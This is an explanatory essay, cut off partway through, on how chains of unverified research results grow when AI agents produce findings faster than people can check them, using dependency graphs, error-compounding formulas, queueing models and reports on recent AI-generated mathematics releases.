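# Chains of unverified results when automated research outpaces verification

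## What it means for research to rest on unverified results

Researchers build on earlier results and seldom recheck them. A new theorem uses lemmas that other people proved, and a data analysis uses other people's measurements and software. This works tolerably well as long as other researchers check results about as fast as new ones appear. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work for long stretches with little supervision, produce results far faster than people do, and checking has not sped up to match. Unchecked results then accumulate, and a finding can come to depend on a long chain of earlier results that nobody has checked.

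A *result* here is one unit of research that others can use, such as a theorem, a measurement or a piece of analysis code.

### Eight results about batteries

Suppose a small group spends eight weeks studying how a battery material wears out, and produces the following.

| Result | Relies on | Check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity measurements | none of the others | a second laboratory repeated them |
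| Fitting code | none of the others | none |
| Wear rate | measurements, fitting code | none |
| Diffusion theorem | none of the others | a computer checked the proof |
| Temperature correction | none of the others | none |
| Lifetime formula | wear rate, theorem, temperature correction | a colleague rederived it from those inputs |
| Charging schedule | lifetime formula | none |
| Comparison with a rival material | measurements | none |

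A *dependency graph* shows each result as a point, with an arrow from it to every later result that relies on it. Arrows run from the fitting code to the wear rate, from the wear rate to the lifetime formula, and from the formula to the charging schedule. The arrows never form a loop, because a result can only use what already exists. A result's *ancestors* are all the results it relies on, directly or through others. The charging schedule has one direct premise and six ancestors, while the comparison has a single ancestor, the measurements.

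Three of the eight results have passed a check, which leaves an *unverified stock* of five, meaning five results in circulation that nobody has adequately checked. This count is easy to make but reveals little about how much damage an error could do. No other result depends on the charging schedule or the comparison, so a mistake in either would hurt only the people who used it directly. Other results already depend on the fitting code, the wear rate and the temperature correction, so a mistake in any of these could affect those results too. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that an unchecked idea is no liability during exploration, as long as everyone can see that it is provisional. In their view, the debt begins when somebody uses the idea in a later claim or decision.

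In the example, others have built upon three unverified results, but this count doesn't show how those results are arranged. *Unverified depth* is the number of unverified ancestors on the chain behind a result. If several chains lead to the same result, its depth is taken from the chain with the most unverified ancestors. The longest chain behind the charging schedule runs back through the lifetime formula, which has passed a check, to the wear rate and the fitting code, which have not, so the schedule has a depth of two. The comparison has a depth of zero even though nobody has checked it, because depth counts only a result's ancestors.

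The size of the stock doesn't determine the depth of the results in it. A thousand unchecked results all have depth zero if they rest directly on the repeated measurements, but in a chain of only twenty, where each rests on the one before, the last has depth nineteen.

The group's *production rate* (λ) is eight results in eight weeks, or one a week. Assuming its members checked as many as they could, their *verification rate* (μ) is three in eight weeks. The *load* (Λ) is the production rate divided by the verification rate, here about 2.7. Whenever the load is above 1, the unverified stock grows. In this group it grows by five-eighths of a result per week, which adds up to the five unverified results after eight weeks.

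Depth depends on load, but also on the *cycle time* (c) and on which earlier results people choose to build on. The cycle time is the time from one result to the next one built on it, which might be two weeks along the line from fitting code to charging schedule. A ninth result has depth three if it uses the charging schedule, depth one if it uses the comparison, and depth zero if it uses the measurements, though the stock rises by one in every case. Any mathematical model of growing research therefore needs an *attachment rule*, an assumption about which earlier results a new one builds on, and the choice of rule strongly affects the depth the model predicts.

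The last term is the *per-step error rate* (ε), the chance that a result is wrong even if everything it relies on is right. For the wear rate, this covers a mistake in the group's own fit but not a bug in the fitting code, which counts as an error in the code. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022), which models how errors persist as knowledge accumulates, calls a result "conditionally true" if its own step is sound, and true only if every step behind it is also sound.

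### Unverified is not the same as wrong

A result belongs to the unverified stock because no one has verified it yet, and it may still be correct. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used groups of coding agents for research in optimization theory and several physical sciences, and found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked. They rightly add that this does not establish what fraction of the unchecked output is sound.

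One episode from their runs shows that a result can lose its verification without being shown false. The agents built software that computes lower bounds for a standard collection of 289 optimization problems, each bound with a certificate that a separate program can inspect. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of the problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the inspecting program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 bounds passed when the agents rechecked the old records. The other 81 lost their certification because they all depended on the same faulty program. The audit did not show that any of those 81 bounds was false, and they may well be correct.

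An unchecked result is about as reliable as the process that produced it, which may be very reliable. One unchecked result from a careful source is seldom a concern, but it becomes a concern when a great many such results all have to be right.

### What a check covers

In the battery example, a colleague rederived the lifetime formula from the wear rate, the theorem and the temperature correction. This is a *local check*, which tests whether a result follows from its premises but takes the premises as given. It establishes only what Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call conditional truth. The colleague's check would catch a dropped factor of two in the algebra, but it would miss a bug in the fitting code, because the bug would corrupt the wear rate, which the colleague didn't question.

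An *independent check* tests a result without relying on its premises. The group could run fifty cells until they die and compare their lifetimes with the formula. If the match is good, the formula can be trusted even if the fitting code is wrong, and the unverified depth of the charging schedule falls from two to zero. But the code and the wear rate remain in the unverified stock, since two errors might have canceled, and anyone who uses the wear rate for another purpose faces the same risk as before. If the check fails, it shows that something is wrong but not which ancestor caused the error.

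A result can also become safe more slowly, if people individually check every step behind it, back to premises that need no further support. Mathematicians who work with proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof, have tools to track this. Large projects in the proof assistant Lean use "blueprints", which are dependency graphs of the definitions and theorems to be formalized. Massot (2024), in *blueprint changes*, announced that his blueprint software would give a darker color to results that are fully formalized together with all their dependencies. A lighter marking can be accurate for a single step without covering the results that step depends on. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the dependencies directly from the Lean code. In its example, the tool marks the proof that a + b = b + a as complete even if a lemma used in the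 proof is still only a placeholder.

Such graphs are rare outside formal mathematics. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, observes that authors have something like a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind but compress it into prose, so every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild it. Even graphs that people draw deliberately contain mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues converted five existing Lean projects to their format, they found missing arrows and a theorem that nothing used. In one project, the graph showed that a lemma's AI-generated proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which led the mathematician Terence Tao to discover that the lemma was misstated. Checking the proof would not have exposed the problem, because a proof can be valid even when it proves the wrong statement.

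Independence is also a matter of degree. A second laboratory that borrows the group's fitting code has not independently checked the wear rate. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that when claims inform one another in a ring, their circulation can look like corroboration. AI models, too, are only partly independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed. So when one model reviews another's work, some of the errors it should catch are ones it would have made itself.

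### The chance that a whole chain holds

Suppose a result depends on D unverified steps, counting its own, and each step fails independently with chance ε. All of them hold with probability

(1 − ε)^D.

If each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten steps are all correct about 60% of the time, and fifty steps about 8% of the time. With a very small error rate, the same decline takes more steps. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces this argument to David Hume and notes that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

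The formula assumes a single chain of steps, but real dependencies branch. The charging schedule depends on the fitting code and the wear rate, and also on the temperature correction, which is on a separate branch. Counting the schedule itself, four unverified steps must all be correct, and the probability of that is about 81% at an error rate of 5% per step. Depth counts only the longest chain, which would give 86%, so it understates the risk of error when a result depends on several unverified branches.

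The independence assumption matters less than it may seem, provided ε is, as above, the chance of error when everything earlier is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of product for chains of intermediate answers that an AI system keeps and reuses, without assuming that the steps are independent. Each factor is the chance that the next step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, and multiplying such factors is always valid.

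Putting an average error rate into the formula is a problem because errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in the written reasoning of AI models, 3.1% of steps contained an error when the previous step was correct, and 8.9% when it was not. An average over all steps mixes the two rates, but a calculation about chains that have held so far should use only the lower one. When only the average rate ε is known, *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts the chance that all D steps hold between 1 − Dε and 1 − ε, which is between 50% and 95% for ten steps at 5%. Clustering pushes the chance toward the upper end by concentrating the errors in fewer chains.

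The assumption that every premise is needed matters more. An ordinary dependency graph shows that a theorem depends on two lemmas, but not whether the proof needs both or whether either would do. *From Sorry to QED* (2026), which deals with repairing AI-written proofs, therefore uses a graph in which one arrow can join a whole set of premises to a conclusion. An argument of twenty steps, in which every step is needed and each has a 1% error rate, fails 18% of the time. If the twenty steps instead form two separate ten-step arguments, either of which would be enough, both fail together only 0.9% of the time.

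Viteri and DeDeo build on this to explain why mathematicians trust long proofs. They analyzed 48 machine-aided proofs and found networks of claims with many paths between any two points. In their model, this structure lets confidence jump to near certainty even when each step is doubtful, and belief in a conclusion can strengthen belief in its premises. But the model describes how people come to believe things, and Viteri and DeDeo note that the same approach can represent false beliefs as well as true ones. Redundant paths protect a result when they are separate, but a reader's growing confidence doesn't prove that they are.

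A result can also be right when something it rests on is wrong. The wear rate might be off by 1% without changing the best charging schedule, and a theorem is sometimes true even though its proof uses a false lemma. The formula gives the chance that everything under a result is correct, so the chance that the result itself is correct may be higher.

### Where the concern comes from

Worry about unreliable research long predates AI agents. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) cites the best-known figures from the replication debate. In 2015, a large collaboration found that only 36% of the psychology studies it repeated gave statistically significant results again, and more than 70% of about 1,500 scientists surveyed had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. The replication literature mostly treats each finding on its own. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues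 point out that it has largely ignored research that is wrong because earlier research was wrong, since such dependencies are hard to trace. But a 36% replication rate is considerably worse if other people spent years building on the failed studies than if those studies were dead ends.

AI agents have made the neglected half of the problem more urgent. Ma argues that the labor of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of that labor without comparably reducing the work of verification. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that attempt whole research projects, is organized around verification because showing that an agent can finish a research task no longer proves much if nobody can check the outcome. Gusev and Bernal Neira expected to need months to review a few weeks of agent output. Celik and Al-Hashimi point to OpenAI's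 release, in October 2026, of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, while mathematicians were still working through a single long proof from the month before.

It is still unclear how bad the problem is. Agents may produce results faster than anyone can check them, but they may also make fewer mistakes per result than people do. Under the chain formula, a longer chain raises the chance of an error, while a lower error rate at each step reduces it. The severity therefore depends on how fast unverified chains grow when production outpaces verification, and whether lower error rates make up for the extra length.

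## Production, verification and the growth of the unverified stock

### The gap between two rates

Suppose the researchers in a field produce λ results a month and can check μ of them. If λ is larger than μ and the checkers never sit idle, the unverified stock grows each month by

λ − μ.

If λ results are produced each month and μ can be verified, with λ greater than μ, the unverified stock grows from zero to (λ − μ)t after t months. If λ is smaller than μ, the checkers clear any backlog and then wait for new results.

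A field that produces 100 results a month and checks 80 has a load of 1.25 results per check. Its unverified stock grows by 20 a month, from zero to 240 after a year. If production then stopped, checking the backlog would take three months. If AI agents raised output tenfold while the number of checks stayed at 80, the stock would grow by 920 a month, 46 times as fast. After a year it would reach 11,040, which would take eleven and a half years to check with no new production.

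Ten times the output makes the stock grow 46 times as fast because the checkers used to absorb most of what the field produced, and they can absorb none of the increase. In general, if output rises by a factor of k, the growth of the stock rises by a factor of

(kΛ − 1) / (Λ − 1),

where Λ is the load before the rise. When Λ is only a little above 1, the denominator is tiny and the factor is enormous. With 95 checks a month instead of 80, the stock would grow 181 times as fast after the change, and with 50 checks only 19 times as fast. Yet these two fields end up in nearly the same position, with 905 and 950 new unverified results a month. So the figure of 46 mostly reflects how well the field was coping before. The 920 is the number to worry about.

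When the load is above 1, people only ever check a share 1/Λ of the output, which falls from 80% to 8% in the example. If they check results in order of appearance, a result that appears after t months waits another (Λ − 1)t months. A result from the end of the first year therefore waits three months at the original load and eleven and a half years at the higher one. Few researchers would wait that long to use a theorem or a piece of code.

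Adding checkers in proportion to output does not stop the unverified stock from growing faster. If the field multiplies its checks by ten along with its output, to 800 checks a month, the stock still grows by 200 a month. To bring growth back down to 20 a month, the field needs 980 checks a month, more than twelve times the original number.

This model leaves out several things, some of which soften its conclusions. For example, old results leave circulation when people stop using them. If 1% of the unverified results drop out of use each month, the stock stops growing once the dropouts match the inflow, at 2,000 results in the original field and 92,000 in the tenfold one. Uneven arrivals have the opposite effect, because they create a backlog even when the load is below 1. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and one checker, the average number of results waiting or under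 review is Λ/(1 − Λ), which gives four at a load of 0.8 and nineteen at 0.95. This backlog stays finite, but at loads above 1 the stock keeps growing until enough results drop out of use to offset the inflow.

In Ma's version of the same condition, a community can keep filtering its literature only while the resources needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stay within what the community can supply. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, call the claims that pile up past this limit "verification debt".

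### When both rates grow

Production and checking may both speed up, since AI can help with either. Suppose production grows exponentially at rate a and checking at rate b, from starting values λ₀ and μ₀. The load after time t is then Λ₀e^((a − b)t), and as long as a backlog remains, the stock is

λ₀(e^(at) − 1)/a − μ₀(e^(bt) − 1)/b.

The table starts each case from 100 results and 80 checks a month and follows it for four years.

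| Production | Checking | Load after four years | Unverified stock after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 1.25 | 960 |
| doubles every year | doubles every year | 1.25 | about 5,200 |
| doubles every year | doubles every two years | 5 | about 17,700 |
| doubles every two years | doubles every year | 0.31 | none |

If production and verification both double every year, the load stays constant and checkers always cover 80% of the output, but the unverified stock still grows exponentially because the unchecked fifth grows with the output. Equal growth rates are therefore less reassuring than they sound. If production doubles every year but verification doubles only every two years, about 68% of the field's output over the four years is still unverified at the end.

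In the last row, checking overtakes production after about eight months, and the unverified stock peaks at fewer than 90 results and is gone after fourteen months. A temporary deficit has little lasting effect on the size of the stock if checking grows faster than production, though people may have built on some of the results before they were checked.

### What AI agents have produced

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, all produced by a model it had not released. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, and the company had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI put everything in a public repository,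 with rules for revising and citing the papers and computer-checkable proofs for some of them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two dependent papers used a construction that failed as a result. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and fixing one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the outlet he was not surprised that one error had led to three withdrawals and that he expected people to find more errors.

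Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were changed, but this is not an error rate. It covers only what people noticed within about a day, and some of the revisions fixed only the wording or a citation. Of the three withdrawals, only one counts toward the per-step error rate, because one step was wrong and two later results inherited the mistake.

Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days for a full human review of each item their agent swarms produced. At that pace, one reviewer would need more than eight years to get through 722 manuscripts, and three days is probably too little for a research paper in pure mathematics. This estimate supports the view of the mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "The beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

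Gusev and Bernal Neira worked on a much smaller scale, with one machine and subscriptions costing $800 a month. In about four weeks their agents produced enough material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programs of laboratory experiments. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts, a long summary document covered nine more, and the other fourteen were still notes. The drafts and documents came to 1,699 pages. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53 items. Gusev and Bernal Neira think this estimate is more likely too low than too high.

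Four weeks contain about 20 working days, so one full-time reviewer could have done about 20 of the 160 days of review that arrived, which gives a load of roughly 8. Two full-time reviewers would bring it down to 4. The agents could have worked faster. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that more than half of the calendar time went to waiting for usage limits on their subscriptions to reset, so the load depended as much on a billing plan as on what the agents could do.

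The estimate is a forecast of work that nobody has yet done, and it covers novelty and usefulness as well as correctness. Checking only whether a particular lemma is right could take less time. The estimate also leaves out the agents' own checking, in which a fresh agent was required to review every result. If that review counts as adequate, the verification load is much smaller, and the swarm was verifying its output almost as fast as it produced it.

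Human review has also failed to keep pace with output in other projects. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a Google system that produced 86 machine-learning papers, of which human reviewers read 33. Another system extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 published papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15 of those, and the system's builders later found that one was already known.

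### Journals, preprints and laboratory code

Growth across science as a whole is slower, but still fast by historical standards. According to publishers' own figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to Elsevier journals rose about 20%, from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature rose more than 30%, to 3.1 million. The number of scientific publications grew by only 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century.

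The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before peer review, received 14.3% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports 230,322 submissions from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. At 26.8% a year, output doubles in about three years, compared with about fourteen years at 5%.

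Mathematics grew even faster, by 33.5%. To estimate how much of this growth was specific to mathematics, Nee and colleagues weighted eighteen other arXiv fields so that their combined growth matched that of mathematics up to the end of 2025. From this blend, they predicted 42,113 mathematics entries for the first eight months of 2026. The actual number was 47,127, which was 11.9% higher. The annual gap had not exceeded 2% in any of the previous four years. The share of authors with at least ten submissions in the eight months more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.49%.

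This is good evidence that something changed in mathematics in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because the method detects an unusual rise without identifying what produced it. Nee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for AI on other grounds, mainly the timing and that mathematical work is comparatively easy to check.

None of these counts measures the number of results. A manuscript that two journals reject before a third accepts it counts as three submissions, and the arXiv lists for single fields include papers cross-listed from other fields. A paper can contain a dozen lemmas that others will use, or none. A count of papers would also miss fourteen of the swarm's potential papers, which existed only as notes because Gusev and Bernal Neira had to ration computing between new results and write-ups. They roughly estimated that writing up a body of results used more computing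 than obtaining it.

Many apparent results also fail inspection. When researchers ran an AI system over 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it flagged 212 candidate solutions. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that of the 200 that people graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries. The count of 212 therefore overstates the new mathematics more than sixteenfold, but it is about right as an estimate of the checkers' workload, because they had to examine the other candidates to find the 13.

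Computer code is an even looser measure of results. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If code were a fair proxy for results, Anthropic's researchers would be producing about 45 times as many. Google DeepMind's experience suggests otherwise. AI also wrote most of its production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the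 company's leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview published in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even if he is right, nobody has shown that progress rises in proportion to code.

Nee and colleagues distinguish the flow of papers, which affects workload and visibility, from their value as knowledge, which depends on whether they are correct, new, robust and useful to others. Estimating the verification load requires a measure between these two, the number of results that other people might rely on. No one seems to have measured this number directly.

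### How much checking gets done

Achim reports that, in data from a large manuscript submission system, the share of peer review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period. For every 100 invitations in 2018, researchers accepted 43. By 2024 there were more than 200 invitations, and researchers accepted more than 44 of them. The supply of reviews in that system therefore held roughly steady or grew, but it fell relative to demand.

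This fits the stock model well, because production is rising while checking stays roughly flat. It doesn't show that AI is responsible, since the decline is older than current AI tools. Achim also cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Reviewing capacity can grow when an institution sets out to expand it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and Zong and Zhang note that more than 20,000 reviewers handled the 2025 submissions. That is nearly one reviewer per submission. These counts don't measure whether the reviewers were as experienced as the smaller pool of earlier years.

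A review can also fall short of an adequate check. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors and weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. If an adequate check has to catch most serious errors, a field that reviews 80 papers a month verifies considerably fewer than 80.

Researchers also do a great deal of checking that never reaches a journal, such as testing a lemma before using it or running someone's code before extending it. Zong and Zhang point out that these checks mostly stay in private notes, so later readers have to repeat them. Ten people may check the same popular theorem while nobody looks at a thousand others. Total hours of checking are therefore a poor guide to the verification rate, which should count distinct results that have passed a check other people can learn about.

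In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A scientist who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains five hours. If those five hours go into new research, both production and checking rise, but the survey doesn't show which rises faster.

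### Scarce checking and authors' effort

So far, production and checking have been two independent numbers. In practice, authors respond to how often people check their work. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this for a conference or journal. They start from what they call verification pressure, which is the load measured in effort instead of results:

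Λ = (claims per unit of time × cost of decisive evidence per claim) / checking capacity.

The cost of *decisive* evidence is the cost of a check divided by how conclusive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof may take months to read but settles the matter, while a cheap simulation that poorly represents the real system settles very little, so decisive evidence can be expensive in both cases. The probability that a given claim receives a real check is

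q = min(1, 1/Λ).

Everything is checked up to a load of 1. Beyond that, the share checked falls as it does in the stock model, to 80% at a load of 1.25 and 8% at a load of 12.5.

When reviewers can't check a claim, they judge it by proxies such as polish or a small gain on a benchmark. You and colleagues ask how closely a venue's scores then follow the true value of the papers. If r is the variance of the proxy errors divided by the variance of true value, they find a correlation of

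1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

With r = 1, the correlation is 0.98 at a load of 1.25 and 0.74 at a load of 12.5.

This formula gives every paper a blend of a real check and a proxy judgment, but You and colleagues assume that each paper receives one or the other. Under that assumption, the term (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q. The correlation is then 0.91 at a load of 1.25, not 0.98, and 0.72 at 12.5. The correction makes little difference when checks are rare, but it means that scores become noticeably less reliable as soon as the load passes 1.

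The more alarming part of the model concerns authors. Each author divides one unit of effort between making the work true (a share e) and making it look good (the rest). The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the reward for work that would survive a check and γ is how well appearances pay when nobody checks. Authors keep adding honest effort until its marginal reward falls to (1 − q)γ. If even the first bit of honest effort earns less than that, they make none at all.

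For example, if the marginal reward for honest effort falls linearly from 1 to zero, then f(e) = e − e²/2. When γ is 1, the best choice of e equals q, and honest effort drops from 80% to 8% as the load rises from 1.25 to 12.5. If AI tools make polish a little more profitable and γ rises to 1.2, honest effort falls from 76% to zero over the same range.

You et al. conclude that exponential growth in AI-generated claims makes this collapse mathematically inevitable unless checking capacity expands, but the model doesn't quite support that. However high the load, (1 − q)γ cannot exceed γ, so if the reward for the first bit of honest effort is always greater than γ, effort never reaches zero. The collapse therefore requires a high reward for appearances as well as a growing number of claims, which is why You et al. let γ rise as AI makes polish easier to produce. That is plausible, but it's an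 assumption about reviewers, who may learn to stop rewarding fluent prose. There is already some sign that fluency means less. A study cited by Achim found that among manuscripts written with language models, more sophisticated writing went with *lower* chances of publication, the reverse of the pattern among manuscripts written by people.

Two further assumptions make the model too pessimistic. The first is that checks fall at random, although reviewers could aim them at claims that look doubtful or important. The second is that authors whose weak work is exposed lose only the benefit of having polished it. If exposure carried a serious penalty, even an 8% chance of a check could keep many authors careful. Despite these objections, the model still supports the modest prediction that, if nothing else changes, authors have less reason to get things right when checks become rare. A high load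 may therefore raise the error rate of new results as well as leave more of them unchecked.

### Why reviewers may withdraw

The verification rate might also fall as results become easier to produce. Achim builds an economic model in which this can happen even when the editor uses the available reviewers as well as possible.

In his model, researchers know how good their own projects are. The editor doesn't, but can see each project's *scope*, meaning how ambitious it is. Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, especially for weaker researchers, so scope was a reasonable sign of quality. The editor uses a submission's scope to decide how deeply to review it. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect it to contribute more to science.

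When AI makes research easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate ambitious projects with little effort. The editor can demand still broader projects from strong researchers to set them apart, but these take longer to review. Alternatively, the editor can stop distinguishing between researchers and give everyone similar reviews, which uses more of the reviewers' time on weak work. Either way, each hour of reviewing produces less verified knowledge. Reviewers notice and offer fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. Past a certain point, making production even easier cannot increase reviewing capacity or verified knowledge, and it may reduce both.

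This result comes from losing an easy way to tell good work from bad, not from sheer volume. Achim shows that if the editor could observe quality directly, the same fall in production costs would never reduce reviewing capacity or verified knowledge and might raise them. A field with some other early signal of quality, such as a reliable automated screen, could therefore avoid most of the damage.

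Such a withdrawal would add little to the stock in the tenfold example. If a quarter of the checking capacity disappeared, checks would fall from 80 to 60 a month, and the stock would grow by 940 a month instead of 920. The field would, however, gain a quarter fewer verified results. Once the load is high, the stock is a poor measure of whether a field's reviewing is in trouble, because its growth depends almost entirely on production.

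The model's account of reviewers has some support, since reviewers in research that Achim cites give a manuscript's expected contribution to its field as one of their main reasons for accepting an invitation. The invitation figures don't yet show reviewers withdrawing, as the total number of acceptances seems to have held up. Achim also assumes that reviewing time grows without limit as projects become broader, which is reasonable for a sprawling empirical study but much less so for a proof that a computer can check. A fall in verified knowledge isn't automatically a loss to society, because lower production costs are also a benefit, and Achim leaves the overall balance open.

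### How long overstated evidence survives

People can trust an unverified result more than its evidence warrants. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) try to measure how much of this misplaced trust exists in a field.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term *phantom evidence* for the amount by which a reader overstates the evidence that a convincing output provides. Suppose a system produces what looks like a one-in-a-million hit, and a reader concludes that it can't be luck. If the system produces only about 50 kinds of output, all of them convincing whether or not anything real is behind them, the chance of getting that hit with nothing real behind it is about one in 50. The reader has then overstated the evidence by a factor of about 20,000. They measure phantom evidence on a logarithmic scale whose unit, the ban, stands for a factor of ten, so the excess here is about 4.3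 bans.

For a whole field, they estimate the total as

inventory = inflow × overstated evidence per item × average lifetime.

The formula comes from Little's law, a theorem about queues. It says that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. If a field publishes 100 overstated findings a year, each overstated by two bans, and a finding lasts ten years before others correct it, the field carries 2,000 bans of phantom evidence. If AI doubles the number of such findings published each year and raises the overstatement to three bans, the total becomes 6,000. Because the three factors multiply, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the total.

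Kamitani and Shirakawa also contrast how quickly phantom evidence appears with how slowly it is corrected. In their running example, a researcher who tries ten analyses a day is more likely than not to get a convincing result within about three and a half days, even if there is nothing to find. They assume the community takes ten years to correct it. AI shortens the first period by making analyses faster to run. It shortens the second less, because correction depends on independent data and independent teams.

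The formula's reliability depends mainly on the lifetime. Little's law describes a system in balance, where items leave as fast as they arrive. A fixed lifetime of ten years assumes this balance, because it implies that corrections increase automatically as the inventory grows. In the tenfold example, 1,000 results arrive each month and the calculated backlog levels off at 120,000. To keep it at that level, the community would have to clear 1,000 results a month, but it has the capacity to check only 80. When the load is above 1, the lifetime gets longer every year, and a calculation that holds it fixed will understate the inventory.

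Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that some findings are never checked, and they call these findings "zombies". Even a small fraction of them makes the average lifetime infinite, unless people eventually forget them. Kamitani and Shirakawa also say that they assume a smooth decay after publication for convenience, rather than deriving it.

Multiplying the averages also leaves out any link between how overstated a finding is and how long it lasts. Suppose half the findings are overstated by one ban and last five years, while the other half are overstated by three bans and last fifteen. The averages are two bans and ten years, which multiply to 20 per finding, but the true figure is 25. If the durations are swapped, so that the most overstated findings are corrected soonest, the true figure is 15. Either pattern seems possible, since striking claims attract scrutiny, while convincing ones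 may discourage it. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing which factor to reduce than for calculating a figure.

The inventory also counts each finding separately, as if correcting one had no effect on the others. The models of authors' effort and reviewers' time treat papers the same way. In OpenAI's release, a single sign error invalidated three manuscripts. No one could have predicted this from the size of the stock, because it happened only because two of the manuscripts used a construction from the third.

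## How unverified results come to rest on one another

How far an error like the one in OpenAI's release spreads depends on which earlier results people choose to build on.

To compare attachment rules, suppose that results appear at a steady rate, that every check is perfect, and that checkers always take the oldest unverified result next. At load Λ, they verify one result for every Λ that appear, so by time t they have verified every result from before time t/Λ and none from after it. At a load of 10, for example, they have verified only the first month's results by the end of the tenth month. The depths below are derived from these assumptions and an attachment rule, not measured.

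### Building on a random earlier result

Suppose each new result builds on one earlier result, which researchers choose at random from everything that exists. Mathematicians call the resulting graph a random recursive tree. Trace the chain backward from the newest result until it first lands among the oldest k results. It is equally likely to land on any of them, so the chance that it passes through the kth result is 1/k. If there are n results, only those after the first n/Λ are unverified. Adding up 1/k from n/Λ to n gives an expected unverified depth of about

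ln Λ.

The depth is 0.2 at a load of 1.25, 2.3 at a load of 10 and 4.6 at a load of 100. It settles at these values as the field grows. Each step takes the chain back to a random earlier point, so it soon reaches the verified part however many results there are.

The number of unverified ancestors varies around the average. At a load of 10, one new result in ten has none, and about one in twelve has five or more. The highest number among 12,000 results is about nine.

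The formula depends only on the ratio of all results to verified ones, so it also works when production and checking speed up. In the earlier example where production doubled every year and checking every two years, 68% of the output was unverified after four years, but the expected depth would be only about 1.1.

Researchers build on well-known results more often than they would if they chose at random. Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite (2019), in *The Longest Path in the Price Model*, study a simple model of growing citation networks that includes this preference. With probability p, a new paper builds on an earlier one chosen in proportion to how many others already build on it; otherwise, the earlier paper is chosen at random. If each paper has one premise, the average chain back to the start of the field has length (1 − p) ln n. Applying the same reasoning to the unverified stretch alone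 gives (1 − p) ln Λ. When p is one half, as in the attachment rule used by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, the depth at a load of 10 falls to about 1.2. Older results have had longer to collect dependents, so popular results tend to be old, and checkers who work from the oldest forward have usually reached them already.

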